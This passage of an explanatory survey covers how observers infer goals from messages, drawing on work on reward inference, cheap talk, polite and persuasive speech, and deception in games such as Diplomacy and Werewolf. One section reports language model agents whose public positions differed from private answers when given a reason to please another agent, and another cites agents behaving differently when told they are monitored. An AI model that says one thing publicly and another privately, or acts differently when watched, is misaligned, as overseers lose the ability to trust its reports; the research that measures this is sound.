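Armstrong and Mindermann show that this difficulty is general. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases the agent has. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

One alternative is particularly awkward. Define −p as the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then:

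(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An agent who pursues a goal well therefore behaves exactly like one who pursues the opposite goal equally badly.

The same is true of messages. Suppose one café customer values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and chooses messages using Jeon and colleagues' formula with a rationality parameter β of 1. A second customer values coffee at −1 and tea at 0, but has a β of −1 and so tends to choose the message that serves them worst. The formula multiplies the reward by β, so the two minus signs cancel, and both customers say "coffee" 62% of the time and "something hot" 38% of the time. More orders wouldn't help the waiter tell them apart. A thank-you wouldn't help either, because a customer who chooses messages backwards might also thank the waiter for the wrong drink.

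Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. The backwards explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations, such as that the customer's only goal was to say the words "something hot", are close to the shortest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account is longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

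### What modest assumptions restore

Nobody takes the backwards customer seriously, but the customer's behaviour alone can't justify dismissing the idea. To do that, an observer needs extra beliefs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". People often agree about what someone else wants, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

In the café, a waiter who assumes only that customers speak truthfully and that α is above zero can infer that "something hot" points to tea, but not how strongly. If both drinks are equally likely beforehand, the probability of coffee after "something hot" is between 0 and 1/3, so tea is at least twice as likely. If some customers who want coffee prefer to be vague, the upper limit rises to 1/2.

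Shah and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulation. They trained a neural network to learn both the biases and the rewards of artificial agents moving around a grid, then measured how much reward someone could collect by acting on what it had learned. The result was 86% of the maximum when training started from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal, and 3% when it did not.

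*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a slightly wrong model of a person affects the reward inferred from their behaviour. It first shows that when actions vary continuously, a tiny difference between the real person and the model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof requires the person's behaviour to differ from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely in practice.

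Their second result gives a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they match. The number c describes how sharply the behaviour singles out one reward function. The result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards. For example, as someone comes to like coffee more, they shouldn't become less likely to order it and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

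Under that condition, improving the speaker model should improve the inferred goals. But this result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function. The limit may also be too loose to be useful if c is small.

### Expecting too careful a speaker

Suppose café customers choose at random among the true messages. Those who want coffee say "something hot" half the time and those who want tea always say it, so the probability of coffee after hearing it is 1/3. An observer who assumes an α of 4 puts this probability at 0.056. When bringing tea, this observer expects to be wrong about one time in 18 but is actually wrong one time in three, and so sees little reason to ask when asking would often prevent a mistake.

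The opposite mistake is also possible. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer to assume a *literal* human, who just pursues the goal, or a *pedagogic* human, who chooses actions that teach the observer what the goal is. In the café, customers who choose any true message can stand for the literal human, and customers with an α of 4 for the pedagogic one. The table shows the average squared error in the probability of coffee, where lower is better and always guessing one half would score 0.25.

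| | Observer assumes any true message | Observer assumes α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer picks any true message | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Customer has α = 4 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations always rank in this order when both sides share the same payoff. If the customer is careful, an observer who expects a careful customer does better than one who expects a literal customer (0.03 versus 0.07), because the first has the right model. An observer who expects a literal customer does better with a careful customer than with a literal one (0.07 versus 0.17), because the careful customer communicates better. If the customer is literal, an observer who expects a literal customer has the right model, and so does better than one who expects a careful customer (0.17 versus 0.22).

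It follows that the pair does better when the observer wrongly assumes a literal speaker than when it wrongly assumes a careful one. But these two mistakes happen with different speakers, and an observer can't choose the speaker. The proof shows that assuming a literal speaker has the better worst case, at 0.17 instead of 0.22. In this example, though, an observer who thought more than about 59% of customers were careful would do better on average by assuming an α of 4.

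Milli and Dragan then tested the idea on data from 60 people who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. A detour across a coloured tile could show that that colour was safe. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew a learner would see their route, and also earned the learner's points. The program had to infer from the routes which colours were safe.

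As the theory predicts, the program did worst when it assumed that people were teaching and they weren't trying to. More surprisingly, the literal program did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The teaching model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the accuracy of the program that assumed teaching fell to 90%, which explains only part of the result. Giving that program a more accurate, mixed model of people didn't help.

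A model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. Milli and Dragan give a numerical example, which can be adapted to a café. Of three customers who want coffee, two say "coffee" and one says "something hot". Of six who want tea, four say "tea" and two say "something hot". One model predicts both groups correctly. A second differs only in predicting that customers who want tea say "tea" one time in three, instead of two. With equal priors, "something hot" is uninformative under the first model, but under the second it gives tea a probability of 2/3, which matches these customers. The second model gives the right answer only because its error cancels the error in the equal prior, since twice as many customers want tea as coffee.

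### The case against literal observers

A literal observer may be too hard to persuade. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape allows only one next move, while the second allows that move and another. Seeing the shared move, a literal robot can raise the probability of the first shape from b to at most:

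2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2. The robot then builds the second shape whatever the person does, so the person can't correct it.

A café regular could have the same problem. Suppose they want coffee nine days in ten and tea on the tenth, and can say only "coffee" or "something hot". A waiter who thinks the regular is equally likely to say any true message gives tea a probability of 18% after hearing "something hot" and brings coffee, so the regular has no way to get tea. A waiter who assumes an α of 4 gives tea a probability of 65% and brings it.

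Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proposed robot reasons that the person would choose the shared move to signal the first shape and the other move to signal the second. They prove that this reasoning can identify the goal in one step, but only when every goal has its own signal, the person loses nothing by signalling, and the person is close to perfectly rational. They tested the approach in a block-building example without human participants. They also argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate.

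More control comes with more errors if the person isn't signalling. If the regular picks any true message, the waiter who assumes an α of 4 brings tea on 45% of visits when the regular wants coffee, while the literal waiter brings the wrong drink on only 10% of visits. The problem is less pressing for conversation than for moving blocks, because a person who can say "tea, please" avoids it.

A listener's wrong assumption about the speaker sometimes does little harm. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated two speakers who used words to pick out an image. A listener who expected concise, carefully chosen messages scored 85.6% with the wordier speaker, while a literal listener scored 85.5%. But both speakers chose their messages for a reason, so the test provides little evidence about a speaker who picks true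 messages at random.

### Do language models notice an unreliable speaker?

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three language models build structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers. Each speaker gave 20 instructions and left out a colour or number in 12 of them. The builder could always fill the gaps left by one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, by copying the previous structure, but doing this for the other, Literal Lisa, was wrong in eight of the 12 cases.

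In one version of the task, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. All three were less confident when Lisa left something out than when Pia did, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. When the instructions were complete, their confidence didn't depend on the speaker. They seem to have learned, to differing degrees, that they could rely on Lisa's words but not her omissions.

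In another version, the models could give up 5 points to ask a question. A correct structure earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 10. Asking was worthwhile if the builder had less than a 75% chance of guessing correctly, so an ideal builder who knew both speakers would ask Lisa 12 questions and Pia none.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
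| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to the ideal pattern. GPT-5.1 almost never asked a question, although it had shown the largest drop in confidence. People adjusted more. The 40 participants who asked any questions did so on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though they received no answers. Participants gave up no points for asking, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the models', and the models date from 2025. The finding still matters for designing assistants, because an accurate estimate of a speaker's reliability is of little use if it doesn't affect what the assistant does.

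### Remedies and what they cost

If an observer is too confident but its errors show no pattern, its rationality parameter is probably set too high. Instead of using a fixed value, the observer can place a prior on the parameter and infer it along with the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include this option in CLIPS.

Suppose the waiter thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer chooses at random among the true messages, and a 50% chance that the customer has an α of 4. After hearing "something hot", the waiter gives coffee a probability of 0.22. If the customer turns out to want coffee, the waiter raises the probability that they choose at random from 50% to 89%. The next time the customer says "something hot", the waiter gives coffee a probability of 0.31, close to 1/3, the correct value for a customer who chooses at random.

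This remedy requires the program to consider every combination of goal and parameter, and the program learns fastest when it is given the speaker's actual goal. The remedy also does little for repeated mistakes with a common cause, because the model treats each mistake as independent of the others.

Another sign that the speaker may not be rational is a request that makes their apparent goal impossible, followed by a sudden rise in the probability of whichever goal is still achievable. The observer may then need a model of someone who plans only a few steps ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents one that allows for mistaken plans, slips in carrying them out, and temporary confusion about the goal. The simulated agent plans for a limited number of steps, acts, then plans again.

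In one maze, the agent used a key on the first of two doors blocking the red gem, leaving none for the second. People watching and the new model both correctly inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A standard noisily rational model instead shifted towards the yellow gem as the likely goal, because it was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. In a spelling task, the agent stacked blocks to spell "paer". People and the new model favoured "pear", while the standard model favoured words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to spell from there.

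The new model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling task, higher than any alternative. But simpler models did slightly better on some simple slips. The extra realism also requires several more settings and an approximate calculation, which the team averaged over ten runs. The experiments used actions, so we don't yet know how well the approach handles muddled requests.

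Other odd requests would be sensible if some fact were different. The observer can then infer the speaker's belief, b, together with the goal:

P(g, b | m) ∝ P(m | g, b) × P(b) × P(g)

This version assumes that the speaker's belief and goal are independent before the message is observed. Suppose half of a café's customers want tea and the other half want coffee, and one in five of each group wrongly thinks the café has no tea. Customers who want tea and know it is available ask for it, and everyone else asks for coffee. One in six of the customers who ask for coffee would therefore prefer tea.

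A customer who wants coffee and a customer who wants tea but wrongly believes the café has none may both order coffee, so the observer can't tell them apart from the order alone. Each belief the observer considers adds another possible explanation for each message, which makes the inferred goal depend more on the priors. A waiter can often avoid this calculation by mentioning that the café has tea and seeing whether the customer changes the order. A change is also good evidence that the observer needs to consider the speaker's beliefs.

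When errors keep going in the same direction and the designer can't identify the cause, the bias can be worth learning from data. Shah and colleagues used a neural network to do this and tested it on 12 kinds of simulated agent, including overconfident, short-sighted and easily tempted ones.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assume noisily rational behaviour | 79.7% |
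| Learn biases, starting from near-optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

All four methods used a neural network as the planner, which reduced accuracy. With an optimal agent, an exact planning program achieved 98.1%, while the network that learned from known rewards achieved 86.9%. Learning also required 8,000 examples and the assumption that the agent had the same biases in every task, though people may plan a holiday quite differently from a tax return.

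Learning a speaker's biases from messages requires records of both what people said and what they actually wanted. UserLM was trained on goal descriptions written by another language model. If that model misunderstood a user, the mistake entered the training data, and collecting more conversations in the same way would not remove it.

Knowing an agent's bias can help an observer infer its goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing between a safe route and a risky one past a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from their choice than from a rational person's.

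## Checking the assumption that the speaker is cooperative

A good liar chooses words to serve a goal as reliably as an honest speaker does, but the liar's goal depends on the listener believing something false. An observer with the correct rationality parameter can therefore still believe the lie.

Suppose a stranger arrives at a settlement and says, "I come in peace." The settlers had put the probability that the stranger was hostile at 0.2. Friendly strangers say these words 90% of the time. The settlers' conclusion should depend on how often hostile strangers say them too.

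| How often hostile strangers say it | Probability of hostility if the stranger says it | Probability of hostility if the stranger doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last row, neither the message nor its absence carries any information. If hostile strangers said it 99% of the time, hearing it would raise the probability of hostility slightly, to 0.22.

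The situation in the first row is unlikely to last. If the settlers lower their guard whenever they hear the words, a rational hostile stranger will say them, since doing so has no downside. As more hostile strangers say them, the settlers' situation shifts to the lower rows of the table. An observer who estimates likelihoods from past encounters can therefore go wrong, because the observer's trust gives speakers a reason to change their behaviour.

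### When talk is cheap

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, it doesn't commit the speaker to anything, and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such a message can reveal when a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

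Suppose a mechanic knows how much work a car needs on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner wants to pay for exactly that much work. The mechanic profits from repairs and always wants the owner to pay for 0.1 more than the car needs. Each is worse off the further the payment is from what they want, in either direction. If the owner believed the mechanic's exact figures, the mechanic would add 0.1 to each. If the owner subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the mechanic would add 0.2.

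The owner can still believe the mechanic if the mechanic uses just two vague words, "minor" for anything below 0.3 and "major" for anything above. An owner who hears "minor" pays for 0.15, the middle of that range, and an owner who hears "major" pays for 0.65. If the car needs exactly 0.3, the mechanic wants the owner to pay for 0.4, which is halfway between the two payments, so both words are equally good for the mechanic. If the car needs less than 0.3, the mechanic does better by saying "minor", and if it needs more, by saying "major", so the mechanic has no reason to lie.

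| Extra work the mechanic wants | The most that words can reveal |
|---|---|
| None | The exact figure |
| 0.05 | One of three ranges, divided at 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | One of two ranges, divided at 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing |

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such ranges exist, but the general result still holds.

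Cheap talk can be fully honest when speakers gain nothing by lying. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a group hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins in. Each person privately knows how burdensome hunting would be for them, and says "yes" or "no" before the hunt. Someone who would find the hunt too burdensome gains nothing by saying "yes", and someone who wants to hunt would ruin the hunt by saying "no". But the words have meaning only by convention. If everyone ignored them, nobody would have a reason to choose them carefully, so they would carry no information.

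In goal inference, the speaker knows its own goal and the listener doesn't. Friendly and hostile strangers both want the settlers to lower their guard, so words alone can't show which kind a stranger is. Café customers, by contrast, get the drink they want by saying honestly whether it is coffee or tea. An observer can therefore ask whether speakers with different goals would want different responses. If they would all want the same response, their words are poor evidence of which goal they have.

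### Polite speakers

Most speakers are neither enemies nor perfect partners. When Bob asks Ann how good his poem was, she may want to inform him, spare his feelings and make a good impression. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extend the RSA model to cover all three aims. In the simpler of their two speaker models, the value of a message to Ann is:

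U = φ × informativeness + (1 − φ) × kindness − cost

Informativeness means the same as in RSA. Kindness is how good a literal listener would think the poem was. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the weight Ann gives to informing Bob. Bob doesn't know φ, so he infers it together with her opinion, as the listener in the kettle example infers the speaker's purpose along with the price.

As a simplified example, suppose Ann is equally likely to think the poem good or bad, and equally likely to care only about honesty or only about kindness. An honest Ann says what she thinks, and a kind Ann always says "good". If she says "bad", Bob learns both her opinion and her motive. If she says "good", three equally likely cases remain. She likes the poem in two of them and cares only about kindness in two of them, so each has a probability of 2/3.

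In the fuller model, Ann also considers what her words will lead Bob to conclude about φ. This helps explain remarks such as "It wasn't terrible", which partly reveal her low opinion while showing that she cares about his feelings.

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what Ann would say about work she rated from zero to three hearts. Participants knew whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both, and they combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with one of four adjectives. When the work was bad and she wanted to be both, they chose "It wasn't" more often. The model with all three aims (informativeness, kindness and self-presentation) explained 97% of the variation in their choices. Removing kindness lowered this to 96%, and removing self-presentation lowered it to 92%. A comparison that penalises complicated models favoured the full version by at least 50,000 to 1.

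When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, the estimated weights were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation, an aim the instructions never mentioned. Yoon and colleagues estimated these weights from many people's choices, but a listener like Bob often has only one remark to go on. The experiment tested what speakers say, not whether listeners infer the weights correctly. The model also predicts that someone who wants to *seem* honest will be more negative than someone who is honest, so even harsh criticism may be partly an attempt to look honest.

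### Persuasive speakers

A persuasive speaker wants the listener to accept a particular claim, whether or not it is true. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, add this aim to RSA:

U = ln L₀(truth | m) + bias × ln L₀(claim | m)

L₀ is the literal listener, and the bias is how much the speaker cares about winning. When the bias is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary RSA speaker without costs.

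This model explains why weak evidence for a claim can count against it. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, jurors may become more inclined to think the defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which a judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant who can see all five, and who wins if the judge says "longer", reveals one. Suppose it is 6 inches long and every length was equally likely beforehand. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2. If the contestant picked the longest stick, the other four are between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the expected average of all five is 4. A contestant who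 always shows the longest stick would need one of about 7.7 inches to bring the expected average up to 5.

The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then judged a contest themselves. On a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant's claim, the 67% who expected the strongest evidence gave an average of 34.7 after seeing weak evidence. The others averaged 50.1. Weak evidence therefore counted against the claim only among participants who expected the contestant to be persuasive, as the theory predicts. But the study did not assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The persuasion model also fitted the judgments only slightly better than an older model in which evidence has to pass a minimum strength.

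A persuader who understands this reasoning may hold back the best evidence to appear neutral. Barnett and colleagues suggest that some participants who expected a weaker stick had this strategy in mind.

### Helping or hindering

An observer may also need to know what one agent wants for another. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), write this as a reward function in which agent A's reward depends on agent B's:

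A's reward = ρ × B's expected reward − cost of A's action

A is helping if ρ is positive and hindering if ρ is negative. An inverse planner can infer ρ from A's behaviour the same way it infers which gem someone wants. Ullman and colleagues did this for shapes that moved around a maze without speaking.

Speech makes the problem harder, because a false statement can come from a hostile speaker who knows the truth or a helpful one who is mistaken. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a test built around this ambiguity. It has 225 simulated household scenes with two characters, shown partly in video and partly in text, and 900 multiple-choice questions. In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. In the question, Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so the best answer is that she is trying to hinder him.

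In each scene, the unknowns are what a character believes about the world, whether the character wants to help or hinder, and what the character thinks the other person wants. Several combinations can explain the same behaviour, so each question includes assumptions about two of these, and the test-taker must infer the third. This gives every question a clear answer, but removes much of the difficulty facing an observer outside the test, who would not be told, for example, whether Jessica knew about the cabinet.

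Shi and colleagues also built a method called LIMP. One model extracts the characters' actions from the video. A language model combines these actions with the text and fills gaps, for example by working out from the conversation which object someone picked up. It then turns each possible answer into a hypothesis H covering all three unknowns and applies Bayes' rule as in the gem hunt, estimating how likely each action and remark would be if H were true, given the events so far. For instance, a character who has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder someone looking for it is unlikely to tell the truth about where it is.

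| | Belief | Help or hinder | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |

Guessing among the three options per question would score about 33%, so the models answering alone were only a little better than chance at telling help from hindrance. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% overall even with a correct list of the actions, which suggests that the video wasn't the main difficulty. Many models could work out what a character believed when told to assume the character was helping, but failed when told to assume the character was hindering. According to Shi and colleagues, language models are better at inventing a lie for a character with a given goal than at recognising a lie and inferring the goal. LIMP uses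 this strength by starting from each possible goal and working out how a character with that goal would behave.

These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better, although researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Who Knows What* (2026). Recent evidence also suggests that language models understate bad motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models rated the motives in short scenarios. Even when a scenario stated a competitive motive, their ratings were sometimes only about half the level typical of texts that state that motive. For other motives, the ratings came close to the typical level or exceeded it.

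### Games with hidden aims

Games in which players hide their aims are a useful test because researchers can compare an observer's conclusions with the truth. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, so any promise may be false.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, looked for proposals that are too good to be true. Their program converts a message into a formal proposal, such as Austria asking Italy to send an army and promising support in return. It then uses CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate each player's prospects under different moves. From these it calculates three quantities:

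- *Bait* is how much Italy would gain by accepting if Austria kept its promise.
- *Switch* is how much worse off Italy would be, having accepted, if Austria broke its promise instead of keeping it.
- *Edge* is how much Austria would gain from Italy's acceptance if Austria planned to break its promise.

In an invented example, Italy expects 10 points if it declines Austria's proposal, 12 if it accepts and Austria is honest, and 7 if it accepts and Austria is dishonest. The bait is 2 (12 − 10) and the switch is 5 (12 − 7). If a dishonest Austria expects 14 points when Italy accepts and 9 when it declines, the edge is also 5 (14 − 9). A small neural network uses these three values and the wording of the message to judge whether the message is deceptive.

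The test used 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of them as lies. When the program flagged a message, it was right 95% of the time. A method using a small Llama model was right 14.7% of the time, less than twice the rate expected from flagging messages at random. The 95% figure doesn't show how many lies the program missed, because a detector can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious ones. The approach also suits lies about moves better than lies such as false excuses or pretended loyalty, and only 286 of the 842 lies in the full collection concerned moves.

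Those 842 lies made up just under 5% of 17,289 messages. Diplomacy players need allies over many turns, so a lie that carries no immediate penalty can still hurt the liar if someone discovers it. An observer who expected a lie whenever one was possible would have been wrong most of the time.

In the game Werewolf, villagers try to identify the wolves among them while the wolves pretend to be villagers. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 language models on 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. The models played villagers and rated their suspicion of both players from −3 to +3 before and after each message.

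After a direct accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. When the model already trusted the accuser, the rise was about the same for either (0.94 and 0.96, including milder suspicions). Yang and colleagues treat this as credulity, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model can't see the accuser's role, and an observer who trusts two people equally has reason to believe them equally. Models also became *less* suspicious of the accuser, even when that player was a wolf, which is harder to justify. It would make sense only if wolves made fewer accusations than villagers, and a wolf loses nothing by accusing someone.

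Models with at least 30 billion parameters used their distrust better than smaller ones. When a wolf they already distrusted accused someone, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the wolf. The study didn't include the leading closed models, and all the players in its games were language models.

Language models have often been poor liars. In *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (2025), Bauer studied Secret Hitler, a game in which a secret team of fascists tries to pass as liberals. The models often gave away hidden information when they played fascists, and their games were about 40% shorter than people's. They also judged other players poorly. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with expert players' votes 59.7% of the time, while simple rule-based programs did so 86.7% of the time.

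*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) found a similar imbalance in newer models. The study covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which a crew tries to find an impostor. A model's rating as a crew member, based on wins, correlated at 0.81 with its skill at detecting impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with its skill at deceiving the crew, and more closely with how well it survived. An observer that does well against such impostors may do much worse against a practised human liar.

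### Public and off-the-record statements

Speakers may also hide their views without any instruction to deceive. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language model agents discuss a promotion, a political bill or the submission of a research paper. On each turn, an agent gave an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential, and then a public answer that the other agent could see. Both answers included a choice between two positions, such as whether or not to promote the candidate.

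In some runs, the researchers gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a grant that depended on the other's goodwill, but never told it to agree. Over 750 runs with ten models, this agent's public and private positions differed 2.8% of the time when it had no added reason to agree, and 39.9% when it had one. Background that reinforced the agent's own role produced a difference of only 0.5%, so extra detail in the prompt wasn't enough to cause the effect. Models varied a great deal.

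| Model | No added reason | Reason from the past | Reason in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Some agents explained the difference in their private answers. One wrote that it had supported a promotion in public partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it thought the evidence for the promotion was insufficient.

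Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the private answers as the models' real beliefs. Both the public and private answers are responses to a prompt, and a model may be acting as it expects a junior colleague to act. Still, an observer who saw only the public positions of the agents under pressure would have been wrong about their private answers two times in five.

### What an observer can do

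One remedy is to give more weight to actions that would be a sacrifice for a speaker with the wrong goal. Suppose the settlers ask the stranger to hand over any weapons, and 60% of friendly strangers agree but only 5% of hostile ones do. Agreement lowers the probability of hostility from 0.2 to 0.02, and refusal raises it to 0.37. The action has to be a bigger sacrifice for hostile strangers than for friendly ones, so an expensive gift is weak evidence of friendliness if a hostile stranger expects to take it back in a raid.

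*Signaling Games* (2007) covers the extreme case in which each kind of speaker has a signal that no other kind can send. At the other extreme, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that as the penalty for misreporting becomes small, the outcome approaches that of cheap talk. A small fee or mild penalty for lying may therefore make messages little more informative than cheap talk.

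Comparing a speaker's words with its later actions also helps, though a speaker may break a promise because it changed its mind. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes of mind from planned deception by recording what language model agents privately intend before they announce a plan and then act. Most observers see only the announcement and the action, so they need several broken promises to be confident that the speaker planned to break them.

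The observer can also treat "this speaker is misleading me" as a hypothesis and infer it along with the goal. Claims the observer can check are especially useful for this. Suppose the settlers ask how many companions the stranger has, then send someone to count them. If friendly strangers answer truthfully 95% of the time and hostile ones 60% of the time, a false answer raises the probability of hostility from 0.2 to 0.67, while a true one lowers it only to 0.14. It would take five true answers to outweigh one false one. People seem to do this checking naturally. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research showing that people are good at tracking how accurate their informants are and develop this skill early in childhood.

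A hostile stranger who expects the settlers to count the companions will tell the truth about their number and lie about something the settlers can't check. Yang and colleagues warn that someone could exploit language models this way, by first earning an agent's trust and then giving it misleading information. A record of honesty on small matters is therefore weak evidence about a claim where lying would gain the speaker much more. Too much suspicion also does harm. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Llama, when simply asked to judge each message, flagged nearly half of them as deceptive, and a player who took those warnings seriously would lose many honest allies.

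Finally, an observer who can see messages to different audiences can compare them. If the stranger promises the settlers peace but tells the companions to prepare an attack, the theory of cheap talk suggests believing the message to the companions, who share the stranger's interests and need to know the real plan. This stops working if the stranger suspects that the settlers can read both messages. Differences in style are poor evidence of a hidden aim, and conflicting facts or plans are more telling. Covas (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, found that language model agents wrote more formally when they were told that human researchers were monitoring them, and that the effect was somewhat smaller when the monitor was an automated system.

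## Helping a user whose goal is still uncertain

An assistant that has estimated the probability of each goal still has to decide what to do. It could pursue the most probable goal, but that is risky when the probability is only 0.4. It could also look for an action that serves several goals, or ask the user. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much a question would bother the user.

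### Inferring the goal and the plan together

CLIPS, the successor to the gem-hunt model, treats this as an assistance game in which the human can speak as well as act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the best strategy for an assistance game is generally too hard to compute exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simplify the game by fixing a model of the human, so the assistant only has to find a good response to someone who behaves as the model predicts.

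As in the gem-hunt model, the person follows a joint plan for both partners and may describe some of it aloud. CLIPS scores their words with a language model and combines the result with their actions:

P(g, π | words, actions) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(wordsₜ | sₜ, π) × P(actionₜ | sₜ, π)

Here g is the goal, π is a joint plan for reaching it, and sₜ is the state of the maze at turn t. The product covers every turn so far, and the only actions in it are the person's.

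The formula includes the plan because several plans can achieve the same goal. For example, someone who finds it tiring to pick up keys will leave more of that work to the robot. In the maze, CLIPS evaluates four gems, four sets of action costs and 33 values of the rationality parameter, or 528 combinations. For each gem, it then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that include that gem.

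In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test cases, the maze contains three red keys and the person says, "Can you pass me the red key?" An assistant that takes the request literally might fetch any of the three, including one that opens nothing useful. CLIPS compares the request and the person's earlier steps with the plans for each gem. It infers that the person is after the yellow gem and needs Key 2 to get there, so it fetches Key 2. Each plan already specifies a key, so CLIPS can infer the goal without first working out which key "the red key" refers to.

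CLIPS can use the same reasoning to correct an incomplete request. In another case, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a = Σ P(g | words, actions) × C(a, g)

C(a, g) is the total cost of reaching goal g if the assistant starts with action a, and the sum runs over all the goals. (The full version also averages over plans.)

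A second test case shows why this differs from pursuing the most likely goal. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the most likely goal according to CLIPS, but opening it would make the green gem unreachable. Door 3 leads to both gems. The table uses invented figures, with a penalty of 30 for failing to reach the right gem.

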